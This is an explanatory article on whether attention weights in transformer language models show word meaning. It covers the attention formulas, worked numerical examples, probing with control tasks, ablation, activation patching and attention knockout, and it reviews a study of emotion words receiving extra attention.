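# Do attention weights show what words mean in transformer language models?

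## What is an attention weight, and what could it say about a word?

A transformer is a neural network that processes text by repeatedly mixing information between positions in a passage. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation, and most large language models since then have used it in some form. The mixing is done by a mechanism called attention, which produces a set of attention weights for every position in the text. The weights in each set are numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, and they set the proportion of information that each position contributes to the next step of processing.

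Attention weights are easy to extract and to draw as lines between words, so researchers soon began to read them as a record of what a model takes from its text. Vaswani and colleagues noted that many of the units computing the weights "appear to exhibit behavior related to the syntactic and semantic structure" of sentences. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts the wave of visualisation work that followed and the 2019 dispute over whether attention explains a model's output at all. People who read the weights this way typically see a weight of 0.57 on "painful" and infer that the model has registered that something was painful. Whether that inference holds depends on what the weight measures.

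### From text to weights

Before a language model processes text, a separate program splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. RoBERTa, a widely studied model, has a vocabulary of 50,265 tokens. Several of these are for the word "dog", because versions with and without a capital letter or a preceding space count as different tokens. The model stores a vector for each token, called its embedding, which is a list of 768 numbers in the base version of RoBERTa. A token has the same embedding wherever it occurs, so "bank" starts with the same numbers in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans, and the model has to use the surrounding text to distinguish the two senses.

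The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector already at that position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the original embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added. The model turns the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

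Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, each with its own attention weights and output. The base version of BERT, the Google model introduced in *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 sets of attention weights for one sentence. Anyone who describes the model's attention to a word has therefore picked one head or taken an average.

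Inside a head, three learned matrices turn the residual-stream vector at each position into three new vectors. The query belongs to the position that gathers information. The key belongs to the position that might supply it. The value vector is what the supplying position passes on. Writing *q*, *k* and *v* for these, with *i* for the gathering position and *j* for a supplying one, the head computes

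$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}},\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}},\qquad o_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j$$

The number *s* is the attention logit, the raw match between a query and a key. The division by the square root of *d*, the length of the query and key vectors, keeps the logits from growing with the size of the vectors. The middle formula is the softmax, which makes every logit positive by exponentiation and then divides by the total, and its result *a* is the attention weight. The head's output *o* is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. (The value vector here already includes the head's output matrix, a rearrangement that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, also adopt because it shows each position's contribution separately.)

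Queries and keys determine how much a head takes from each position, while the value vectors determine what it takes. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are completely separable. Much of the trouble with reading meaning off attention weights comes from this separation, because a weight is a single number computed from queries and keys and doesn't include the content in the value vectors.

Not every current model uses these formulas throughout. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka finds recent models structurally close to GPT-2 from 2019, with modest changes such as letting several heads share keys and values. Some newer designs replace most of the softmax layers with linear attention, which carries forward a running summary of the text. The largest Qwen3.5 model uses full softmax attention in only 15 of its 60 attention layers, according to *Massive Activations in Hybrid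 Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026), and Solar Open 2 uses it in 12 of 48, according to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026). A map of softmax weights from either model therefore covers a quarter of the layers that move information between words.

### One sentence, worked through

Take the sentence "The ending was painful" and a head in the first layer of a model like BERT. Let the gathering position be "ending", and suppose its query matches the four keys with logits of 1.0, 0.5, 0.2 and 2.0. (The numbers are invented, and the example leaves out the special markers that BERT adds around a text.)

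| Token | Logit | Exponential of the logit | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.21 |
| ending | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.13 |
| was | 0.2 | 1.22 | 0.09 |
| painful | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.57 |

"Painful" gets more than half of the attention. If we replace it with "joyful", the new key could give the same logit of 2.0, because many different vectors have the same dot product with a given query. The other three tokens have not changed, so every weight in the row would then stay the same, including the 0.57. The value vector, however, would change. If one of its entries tracked pleasantness, with −1 for "painful", +1 for "joyful" and 0 for the other tokens, the head would add −0.57 to that entry for "painful" and +0.57 for "joyful". The attention maps would be identical, so a reader could not tell from the weight alone which meaning the word has.

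A trained model may give "painful" and "joyful" different logits, and the weights would then reflect some of that difference. 144 weights also carry more information than one does. Attention patterns, taken together, could therefore still vary with meaning, but the example shows that we can't read a word's meaning from the size of a weight.

A second complication is that the softmax makes every weight depend on all the logits. Raising the logit of "The" from 1.0 to 3.0, with the others unchanged, lowers the weight on "painful" from 0.57 to 0.24, although neits key nor its value has changed. Adding 10 to all four logits changes none of the weights. Because a weight is only a share of the total, a word can get 0.57 in one sentence and 0.24 in another even if it matched equally well in both. This matters a good deal in practice, since in many heads one position with little meaning of its own,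 often the first token, gets a large part of the total (an attention sink).

Attention weights also depend on which positions a model lets each token attend to. BERT learns by filling in hidden words, and each position can attend to positions on both sides. GPT models learn to predict the next token, and Devlin and colleagues write that each token in them can attend only to context on its left, though it can also attend to itself. The model sets the logits of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives them a weight of exactly zero. In a GPT model with the same logits, "ending" would divide its attention between "The" and itself, at 0.62 and 0.38, and give none to "painful". The meaning of "painful" could then affect only its own position and later ones. Words near the start of a text can receive attention from more positions than words near the end, so a plain total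 of attention received will favour early words whatever they mean.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that attention "shows meaning" may be making any of three claims, and they often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that words of some semantic kind, such as emotion words, receive more attention on average than other words. This could be true without any weight revealing which emotion a word expresses, and testing it requires comparison words of similar frequency, position and length. A model could also treat the groups differently without giving them different weights, because the difference may be in the value vectors. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, ran 992 Wikipedia passages through BERT and compared how common each word is with the average weight it receives and the average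 length of its value vector. Commonness had almost no correlation with the weight (0.06, or 0.28 without punctuation and special markers). Its correlation with the length of the value vector was 0.75, with rarer words having longer vectors. BERT therefore reduces the influence of very common words such as "the" mainly through their shorter value vectors, and the weights alone would not show most of this effect.

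A more specific claim is that attention between two words tracks a relation between their meanings. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) give the example of a head that attends from "Labradoodle" to "dog", which an observer might take as a sign that the head captures the relation between a breed and its species. They point out that this reading rests on two assumptions that researchers rarely test: that the vector at a position still stands for the word at that position after several layers of mixing, and that the weights reflect the flow of meaningful content. Neither assumption follows from the formula. A plausible-looking attention map is not enough evidence either, because the maps still looked linguistically structured when they shuffled the token embeddings or added noise to the logits.

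The strongest claim, and the one that most casual uses of attention maps presuppose, is that a weight shows how much a word influenced the output. The formula for *o* already gives a reason for doubt, since a large weight on a very short value vector adds very little. Direction matters as well, because value vectors can cancel each other out. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, put the pieces together by asking how much of a layer's output each token accounts for. The answer is a product of three factors:

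$$c_{ij}=a_{ij}\times\frac{\lVert v_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\times\cos(o_i,v_j)$$

that is, the attention weight, the relative length of the value vector, and how far the value vector points the same way as the output. (With several heads, *o* stands for their combined output.) The contribution can be negative, which an attention weight never can.

In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the attention weight alone explained 5.5% of the variation in these contributions. Most of the mismatch comes from the first token, which receives a lot of attention but contributes little. Without that token, the weight explains 44.9% of the variation, and weight and direction combined explain 83.4%. The weight is therefore a useful guide to the other tokens, but it leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. A token's contribution to a layer's output may also be an imperfect measure of its effect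 on the prediction, because many layers lie between the two. Cunningham and Muça Cirone therefore also removed tokens from the computation in order of importance and measured how much the model's predictions worsened. Of the four rankings they compared, the one based on raw attention weights performed worst.

Each claim can be true or false regardless of the others. A head could give emotion words twice the usual attention but pass on almost no information from them. Another head could link each pronoun to the right noun without the model using that link to produce its answer.

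### What can be decoded and what the model uses

Information is *decodable* from a model's internal numbers if someone can recover it from them, usually by training a simple classifier called a probe. The model *uses* the information if its output would be different without it. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tested for use by erasing a property, such as part of speech, from a model's vectors and checking whether the model's word predictions changed. A probe's accuracy in recovering a property poorly predicted whether the model used it.

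A small experiment by Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, illustrates the gap between what can be decoded from a model and what the model uses. They trained tiny transformers, with two layers of one head each, on strings of nested brackets, where every closing bracket has to match the most recent one still open. A probe could read the depth of nesting from the residual stream fairly well (a correlation of 0.67 on the harder versions of the task), but removing the directions it had found did not reduce accuracy. They then blocked attention from the closing bracket to the opening bracket it had to match. Accuracy on widely separated pairs fell by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.014 when they blocked a randomly chosen link. The attention weight on the correct bracket was close to 1, so in this case it did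 identify a link the model relied on. But this is a very favourable case, because each layer has only one head and the answer depends on a single earlier token. Further tests also suggested that depth plays a part in computing where the attention goes, so the probe result may not mean that the model ignores depth.

The same gap appears in full-sized language models. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) took a probe that uses a model's activations to predict whether a statement is true, and split it into smaller features. The features closest to the probe's direction were not the ones with the most effect on behaviour. Selecting features by both closeness and how active they were changed the model's answers in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as selecting by closeness alone.

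A model always uses its attention weights to compute its output, but it is an open question whether it uses the variation in them that correlates with meaning. Suppose a probe could tell positive from negative words by the 144 attention weights each word receives. Valence would then be decodable from attention, but the model's prediction might depend either on those differences or on the value vectors, which carry the same information more directly.

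There is good evidence that word meaning can be decoded from a model's token embeddings, the fixed vectors that go into the first layer, before attention has played any part. In *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, Grindrod and Grindrod (2025) used an algorithm to sort RoBERTa's token embeddings into 200 clusters by proximity. They discarded 74 clusters of word fragments, symbols or variants of a single word. Among the rest, they identified 67 whose words were clearly related in meaning, including clusters for family relations, clothing and body parts, one around "horrible" and "disgusting", and another around "fantastic" and "amazing".

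To check this impression, they used lists of words that people had rated for five properties: valence, concreteness, iconicity (how far a word's form resembles its meaning), taboo, and age of acquisition (the age at which people learn the word). For each cluster, they tested whether its ratings could plausibly have come from a random draw from the whole vocabulary. Valence ratings run from 1 to just under 9, and 79% of the 340 rated words in the "horrible" cluster score below 4, compared with 18% of all rated words. None of 100,000 random draws of the same size came close to that 79%. By this test, 60 clusters were sensitive to concreteness, 36 to age of acquisition, 27 to valence, 9 to iconicity and 6 to taboo, and 73 were sensitive to at least one of the five.

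Grindrod and Grindrod caution that a cluster may follow a property that merely correlates with the rating. They also report that two of the six taboo results were sampling errors, and they have doubts about iconicity in general. This sort of evidence calls for care more broadly, too. Abdelhalim and colleagues trained models to predict human ratings of words from BERT's embeddings and got a correlation of 0.74 on one set of ratings, but they still got 0.30 after shuffling the ratings to make them meaningless. The cluster study is less exposed to this problem, since it trains no predictor and compares each cluster with random draws. Its main result looks solid: much of what "painful" means, including that it is unpleasant, is in the embedding before any head has computed a weight, though the model may not use all of it.

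## What kinds of test could show that attention marks meaning?

A useful test has to show that attention weights vary with a word's meaning, not just with its frequency or position, and that this variation affects what the model predicts. The embedding of "painful" already contains the word's unpleasantness, so we learn little about attention by finding traces of that unpleasantness somewhere inside a model. Researchers can see what the weights vary with by recording them, but to find out whether the variation affects predictions, they have to intervene by changing something inside the model and checking whether its output changes.

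In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a human reader, from a faithful one, which correctly predicts what happens when someone alters the model. An attention map that highlights "painful" in a film review is plausible but may not be faithful.

### Recording the weights

The simplest test uses an emotion lexicon, a list of words with human ratings of their emotional meaning. A researcher runs many sentences through the model, records how much attention each word receives, and compares this with the ratings. It is best to do this for each head separately. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, scored heads by the average weight they gave to the immediately preceding token, and the same kind of score works for emotion words:

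$$R_h=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(i,j)\in E}a^{(h)}_{ij}$$

Here *E* is the set of all pairs in which position *j* holds an emotion word and position *i* can attend to it. A higher score for emotion words than for comparable neutral words would support the claim that emotion words receive extra attention. It would not show what the head does with them, and Trott calls an attention pattern a necessary but not sufficient condition for establishing a head's function. A null result is also weak evidence, because an average over heads can hide one head that responds strongly, and a correlation with valence can miss a head that attends equally to "painful" and "joyful" but ignores neutral words.

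Minimal pairs give tighter control. A minimal pair is two inputs meant to differ only in the feature being tested, such as "The ending was painful" and "The ending was joyful". Any difference in the weights must then come from the changed word. In a GPT model, positions before that word can't attend to it, so their weights should be identical in both sentences, which is a useful check on the code. But the two words also differ in ways other than meaning. One may be rarer, or the tokenizer may split it into two tokens, which shifts every later position. A difference in one pair therefore shows only that the head responds to some property of the word, and it takes many pairs to show that this property is its meaning.

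### Probes and control tasks

A probe can detect patterns spread over many heads. For valence, its input could be a word's attention weights or the residual-stream vector at the word's position. High accuracy on new examples shows that valence is decodable, but low accuracy doesn't show that it is absent, since a different probe might find it.

The probe may also have learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to recognise parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an earlier language model. They then gave each word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 parts of speech, used that label wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe on the random labels. A probe can only solve this control task by memorising which word has which label. Their measure, selectivity,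 is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, because it could memorise almost any labelling. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, but the second was more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make it easier to tell which word is which.

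Valence belongs largely to the word itself, so a probe could pass by memorising that "painful" is negative. The obvious remedy is to test the probe on words absent from its training data, whose labels it can't have memorised.

Position is another easy cue for probes on attention weights. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in probes that predict whether copying a model's hidden state into another run will recover the right answer. States from early positions recover it more often than states from late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The paper therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases at the main layers. A study of valence could likewise shuffle its labels among words at the same position.

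Control tasks have critics. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on real parts of speech. That gap, called selectivity, was the smallest of any probe in the comparison, although other tests indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a random labelling can't be recovered from the model's own vectors. This objection seems fair, because the labels depend only on which word it is, and the vectors usually contain that information. Barez and colleagues recommend also training the probe on random vectors as a second baseline.

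### Removing or replacing what a head writes

Head ablation removes a head's contribution and runs the model again. Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero, while mean ablation replaces it with its average over many inputs. If the prediction gets worse, the model was relying on the head for something. Kadem and Zheng recount that when Michel and colleagues removed each of BERT's 144 heads in 2019, most of the removals made little difference, and the heads with the highest average weights were not necessarily the most important.

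Ablation is an imprecise way to test whether attention marks meaning. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) illustrate this in *How to use and interpret activation patching* with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". A model's activations for this prompt encode that it is in English, concerns a landmark, and states a location. Ablation can harm the prediction by disrupting any of these. It also removes a head's entire output, whatever its attention weights were, so it can't show whether those weights marked anything.

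Activation patching is more specific because it changes only what differs between two inputs. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs. Applied to our example, the researcher would:

1. run the model on "The ending was painful. Overall, the film was" and save its internal values;
2. run it on the same text with "joyful" and record the output;
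3. run the "joyful" text again, but replace one head's output with the saved value from the "painful" run.

A convenient measure of the output is *m*, the model's logit for "bad" as the next word minus its logit for "good". The restored share of the difference is then

$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{joyful}}}{m_{\text{painful}}-m_{\text{joyful}}}$$

which is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it makes the model respond as though it had received "painful". A high value shows that the head's output is *sufficient* to carry the difference. Copying in the other direction, from the "joyful" run into the "painful" run, tests whether the output is *necessary*. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions can give different answers. If either of two heads can do the job alone, then spoiling one of them changes nothing, but restoring either one works. If the model needs both, spoiling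 either one does damage, but restoring one is not enough.

The results also depend on the choice of second input. Some researchers add random noise to the key word's embedding instead of replacing the word. When Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on factual questions in GPT-2 XL, noise produced peaks in the measured effect two to five times as high as replacement did. In another task, noise made one early head appear to harm performance, although earlier work had found that it helps. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise creates inputs unlike those in the training data, and they recommend replacing words.

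### Changing the weights themselves

Attention knockout stops one chosen position from attending to another. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) did this by setting the attention logit to minus infinity before the softmax, in every head of several neighbouring layers. It used prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which a model should complete with "Apple". Blocking the last position from attending to the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the predicted word by up to 60%. Since only attention moves information between positions, the last position must take information that matters for the prediction directly from the subject in those layers.

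A knockout changes the weights on the remaining connections, since they still have to sum to 1, although *Back to the Question* (2026) describes it as leaving the model's parameters and all its other connections unchanged. The derivation in *WISH* (2026) divides each remaining weight by one minus the total weight of the blocked positions. In our earlier example, where "ending" gave "painful" a weight of 0.57, blocking "painful" multiplies the other three weights by 2.3, raising the weight on "The" from 0.21 to 0.49. The head loses the value vector of "painful" and gets much more of the other value vectors. Blocking a position with a large weight therefore disturbs the head more than blocking one with a small weight, so a fair control has to block a similar amount of attention.

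A gentler method adds a number *b* to the attention logit. The new weight is

$$a'_{ij}=\frac{a_{ij}\,e^{b}}{1-a_{ij}+a_{ij}\,e^{b}}$$

With *b* = 1, the weight on "painful" rises from 0.57 to 0.78, and with *b* = −1 it falls to 0.33. Knockout is the limit as *b* goes to minus infinity. Small biases keep the weights within a range the model often produces, and testing several values of *b* shows whether the output changes steadily with the weight. If it does, the model is sensitive to how much attention the word receives, but this doesn't show that the weight carries the meaning, because a larger weight also passes on more of the word's value vector.

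### Freezing the weights while the values vary

Knockout and logit bias change where a head attends, which depends on its queries and keys. Ablation removes what it writes, and patching its output replaces the weights and the values together. To separate them, we can freeze one while changing the other. Suppose that sentence A contains a neutral word and sentence B has "painful" in the same place. The difference between a head's outputs at some later position splits exactly into three parts:

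$$o^B-o^A=\sum_j(a^B_j-a^A_j)\,v^A_j+\sum_j a^A_j\,(v^B_j-v^A_j)+\sum_j(a^B_j-a^A_j)(v^B_j-v^A_j)$$

The first sum is the effect of changing only the weights, the second is the effect of changing only the value vectors, and the third appears only when both change.

In another invented example, the head gives the neutral word a weight of 0.40 and "painful" a weight of 0.57. One entry of the value vector, which represents unpleasantness, is 0 for the neutral word, −1 for "painful" and 0 for all other tokens. The full change in that entry of the head's output is −0.57. Swapping in only the weights from B changes nothing, because the entry is 0 for the neutral word. Swapping in only the value vectors gives −0.40, and the remaining −0.17 needs both. In this case the attention difference does affect the output, but only by scaling the content that the value vector supplies.

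Patching can also test queries and keys separately. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) searched 1,152 heads in a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text) by patching the query of one head at a time. Barez and colleagues explain that Circuit Tracer, a popular tool that maps how features inside a model affect each other, holds attention patterns fixed while it traces other effects. Its maps therefore show what passes through the existing pattern, but not why a head attended where it did.

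### How interventions mislead

Ablating an attention head can make it look much less important than it is, because the model may have another way to get the same information. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer, another layer often compensated. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation at about 0.7 of the original effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured single heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens and found compensation in many later heads too, though it was incomplete.

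Blocking an attention link can have almost no effect if the information can take another route. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* tested a model that had to read a letter from an image and give it after a colon. When the researchers blocked the colon's attention to the image, 98.5% of the answers survived. When they instead blocked a few tokens before the colon, 96.4% survived. Either result alone would suggest that the link was unimportant. But when they blocked those tokens along with 32 heads at the colon, only 2.6% of the answers survived.

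Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, question whether compensation is a response to damage. In four language models judging whether statements were true, they found one or two neurons that carried about half of the effect on the verdict. They set these neurons to a series of levels between their values for true and false statements, and measured what later units did. For 68 of 81 units, the unit's contribution changed in proportion to the level. Most of these units already counteracted the neurons in the intact model. Weakening the neurons also weakened this counteraction, which looks like repair even though no new mechanism has switched on. Ahmad and colleagues also argue that zero and mean ablation remove different and uncontrolled amounts of the signal. Two studies could therefore report different effects for the same component because they used different ablations.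 This is a good reason to use several strengths of intervention, as a logit bias allows.

Interventions can also make a model's output worse for reasons unrelated to meaning, because any large change may put the model in a state that never occurred in training. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing each ablation with the removal of randomly chosen components of the same size, and checking whether unrelated behaviours also get worse.

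### Several methods on one model

Few studies use all these methods on the same model, but *Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) comes close. It studies Laya, a transformer that picks one of several options for a text, such as the department that should handle a complaint. Each option has a name and a description, preceded by a marker token where the model's score is read. The researchers moved the names onto the wrong descriptions to see whether the model would follow the name or the description. On 320 sampled questions, a version they had fine-tuned followed the name 66.9% of the time.

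Blocking attention from each marker to its option's name in layers 14 to 17 of 28 reduced this figure to 16.2%. Accuracy on ordinary questions barely changed, from 90.3% to 90.0%, so the knockout had not simply broken the model. Blocking the markers' attention to the question, the text or the other options never changed the figure by more than 5.9 points. The patching results were consistent with the knockout. Copying in the markers' vectors from an ordinary run recovered almost none of the lost margin before layer 13, but most of it from layer 16 onward.

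A probe, by contrast, could identify the name at the marker with over 90% accuracy from the first layer, long before the model relied on it. The researchers tried to test a related probe by erasing the direction it had found, and the model's choices stayed the same. But erasing that direction changed the scores even less than erasing a random direction, so they rightly drew no conclusion from the result.

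Khan and colleagues' comparison of attention weights with causal effects is the most relevant result here. Across groups of layers, the average attention to the name correlated well with the effect of blocking it (0.73). Across the 448 individual heads, attention to the name did not correlate with the effect of ablating the head (0.01). The two figures are not quite comparable, because the layer test blocked only the links to the name, while the head test removed the head's entire output. The layer figure also rests on just 13 overlapping groups. Still, the study gives little support for assuming that a head with a high weight matters. Khan and colleagues also wrote down twelve predictions beforehand, and nine failed, including the one about which layers would matter.

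### A matched-word test, step by step

Suppose we want to know whether a GPT-style model with 144 heads marks the emotional meaning of "painful" through attention. We need a neutral word with the same number of letters and tokens, the same part of speech and a similar frequency. "Gradual" might do, if word counts, valence ratings and the model's own vocabulary confirm the match. Our two texts are:

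- "The ending was painful. Overall, the film was"
- "The ending was gradual. Overall, the film was"

The word that differs has the same position in both sentences. The two words should also be about equally predictable, since "gradual" may be a more surprising way to describe an ending, and a head could respond to surprise rather than to meaning. One pair proves very little, so we need a few hundred, with different words and sentences. We also need pairs of neutral words for comparison, because any two words will produce somewhat different weights.

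We can measure attention by taking each head's weight from the final "was" to the emotion word, subtracting the weight to its neutral partner, and averaging over the pairs. With 144 heads and the usual 5% threshold, about seven would appear to differ by chance, so we should choose heads on half of the pairs and test them on the other half. Comparing the logits would also help, since a weight can change just because another token's logit has changed.

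One test is to block the final position's attention to the word in the chosen heads, in both texts, and measure *m*, the preference for "bad" over "good". The result to look for is a smaller gap in *m* between "painful" and "gradual", because an equal drop in both texts would mean that the heads were supplying something the two words share. Two controls are to block the same heads' attention to another word with a similar weight, and to block attention to the original word in randomly chosen heads.

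The information may also reach the final position indirectly, through the full stop or "film". We can check for this by blocking all later positions from attending to the word. If we do this in every head and layer, the two texts must give exactly the same output, because they differ only in that word. Any remaining gap means the code has a mistake.

One test is to **swap the value vector**. We run the "gradual" text with the chosen heads' attention weights frozen, but replace the value vector at "gradual" with the one from "painful". If *m* moves towards its value for "painful", these heads can pass on the difference in meaning without any change in their attention weights. We then keep the original value vectors and copy in the attention weights from the "painful" run. Only this second swap tests whether the difference in attention has an effect of its own. Heads in later layers will recompute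 their attention weights after either swap, so to measure the direct effect alone, we should repeat the test with those weights frozen too.

The table shows which interpretation of the chosen heads each combination of results supports. "Blocking" is a yes if it shrinks the gap between the two texts by more than the controls do, and "value swap" is a yes if it clearly moves *m* towards "painful".

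| Weights differ? | Blocking? | Value swap? | What the results support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The model uses meaning that passes through these heads. The weights mark it, but swapping the weights alone must show whether the difference in attention matters. |
| Yes | Yes | No | The difference in weights may itself be the signal. Swapping the weights alone would test this. |
| Yes | No | Yes | The heads can pass on the meaning, but another route probably supplies it when they are blocked. |
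| Yes | No | No | Attention correlates with emotional meaning, with no sign that the model uses it here. |
| No | Yes | Yes | The model uses meaning that passes through these heads, and an attention map would miss it. |
| No | Yes | No | The results conflict, and the blocking may have disturbed the model in some other way. |
| No | No | Yes | The heads can pass on the meaning, but the model doesn't depend on them and the weights don't show it. |
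| No | No | No | There is no evidence that these heads handle the difference. Other heads still might. |

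## Do emotion words receive more attention than other words?

Direct evidence supports the most modest claim, that emotion words get more attention on average. In *Structured Self-Attention Weights Encode Semantics in Sentiment Analysis*, Wu, Nguyen and Ong (2020) trained two small transformers to judge how positive or negative a text is, and found that strongly positive and strongly negative words got more attention than neutral ones. In this early study, each model had 6 layers of 8 heads and 4 to 5 million parameters, whereas current language models have billions.

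### Tracing attention back to the words

Wu and colleagues wanted one attention score per word, but each of their models computed 48 sets of weights, and above the first layer every position already holds a mixture of several words. Their method, layer-wise attention tracing, follows the weights from the top of the model back down to the text. It starts at a pooling layer above the six ordinary layers. This layer gives each position *i* a weight *p* and adds up the final vectors in those proportions, which produces one vector for the whole text. With *h* for the head and *l* for the layer, the three steps are

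$$A^{(7)}_{h,i}=p_i,\qquad A^{(l)}_{h,j}=\sum_i a^{(h,l)}_{ij}\,A^{(l+1)}_{h,i},\qquad A_j=\sum_{h=1}^{8}A^{(1)}_{h,j}$$

The first formula sets every head's starting scores to the pooling weights. The second moves the scores down one layer. It divides each position's score among the positions that position attended to, in proportion to its attention weights, then adds up the shares for each position below. After six such steps, the third formula adds the eight heads' scores for each word.

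Suppose a model with one head and one layer processes the text "was painful", and its pooling layer gives 0.3 to "was" and 0.7 to "painful". In the layer below, "was" gives 0.6 of its attention to "painful", and "painful" gives 0.8 to itself. The traced score of "painful" is then 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.74, and "was" gets the remaining 0.26. The calculation does not use value vectors.

Finally, Wu and colleagues applied a softmax to each text's scores so that they add up to 1, then averaged each word's score over all its occurrences in the test texts.

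### A U-shaped curve

One model learned from SST-5, a set of film review sentences that crowd workers had sorted into five classes from very negative to very positive. The sentences average 19 tokens, and the model classified 47.5% of the test sentences correctly. The other model learned from SEND, which contains 193 transcripts of people telling emotional stories from their own lives, with ratings of how positive or negative the speaker seemed at each moment. This model predicted the average rating for every five seconds of speech, or about 13 tokens. Its agreement with the ratings was 0.54, where 1 is perfect, slightly better than the 0.50 that people achieve.

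"Painful", "sorry" and "unsatisfying" were among the words with the highest scores in the film reviews, and "congratulations", "freaking" and "comfortable" in the life stories. To go beyond such examples, Wu and colleagues used an emotion lexicon of nearly 14,000 words, each with valence ratings from about 20 volunteers on a scale from 1 to 9. They expected attention to be high at both ends of the scale and low in the middle, so they fitted a curve:

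$$y=b_0+b_1x+b_2x^2$$

Here *x* is a word's valence rating and *y* is the average attention score the curve predicts for it. A positive *b*₂ means the curve bends upward like a U. The value of *b*₂ was 0.283 for the 2,335 film-review words in the lexicon and 0.242 for the 660 life-story words, with *p* below 0.001 in both cases.

These coefficients are hard to interpret by themselves because Wu and colleagues rescaled the valence terms before fitting the curve. The *t*-values, 7.04 and 6.21, are more informative, and imply that the curved term explains about 2% of the variation in attention between words in the film reviews and about 5.5% in the life stories. The pattern is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is far too weak for us to judge from a word's attention score whether that word is emotional. We also couldn't use the score to identify which emotion a word expresses, since a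 U-shaped curve puts "painful" and "joyful" at a similar height.

Wu and colleagues also computed a gradient score, which measures how strongly the model's output responds to small changes in a word's embedding. Gradient scores showed no clear curve (*p* = 0.19 for the film reviews and 0.28 for the life stories), so they suggest that looking at attention alone may be of some use. I would not put much weight on this contrast. A significant result for one measure and a non-significant result for the other do not show that the two measures differ, and their correlation on the film reviews was 0.80. If they do differ, the less welcome possibility is that the model attends more to emotional words without its output being more sensitive to them.

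Wu and colleagues also looked for heads that specialise in emotional words. In the life-story model, 24% of head 4's traced attention went to very negative words, compared with about 15% for the other heads, counting only texts that contain such a word. But the 24% describes a chain of six heads, one from each layer, rather than any single head, because the second tracing formula links each head only to the head with the same number in the next layer. In the model itself, the feed-forward part mixes the outputs of all eight heads before the next layer, so head 4 in one layer has no special connection to head 4 in another.

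### What else could produce the curve

The regression includes only valence. Strongly emotional words may also differ from neutral ones in frequency, part of speech and position, and any of these could affect attention. In film reviews, for instance, many emotional words are adjectives that state the verdict, and a model might learn to attend to adjectives in general. Frequency may be a smaller worry, since Kobayashi and colleagues found only a weak link between how common a word is and the attention it receives, but they studied a different model, BERT. Frequency is also not difficult to check. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026), which studies internal representations rather than attention, compares 50 positive with 87 negative emotion words and reports no detectable difference in frequency.

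Text length also distorts the scores. Because the scores in each text add up to 1, the average score is 0.10 in a ten-token text and 0.04 in a 25-token text. A word that people mostly use in short, blunt reviews will get a high score whatever it means. The final softmax also exaggerates large differences. Each of the eight heads contributes a total of 1, so the values entering the softmax add up to 8. If one word in a 19-token review has half of that total and the other words share the rest equally, the softmax raises its share from 0.50 to 0.71.

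Tracing also leaves out much of the model. Wu and colleagues ignored the feed-forward parts and the residual connections because they wanted to study the attention weights alone. But the residual connections carry each position's own vector up through the layers, so a word that no head attends to can still contribute to the result, even though tracing would give it a score of zero. Tracing ignores the value vectors too, so a word with a high score may not have a large influence on the output.

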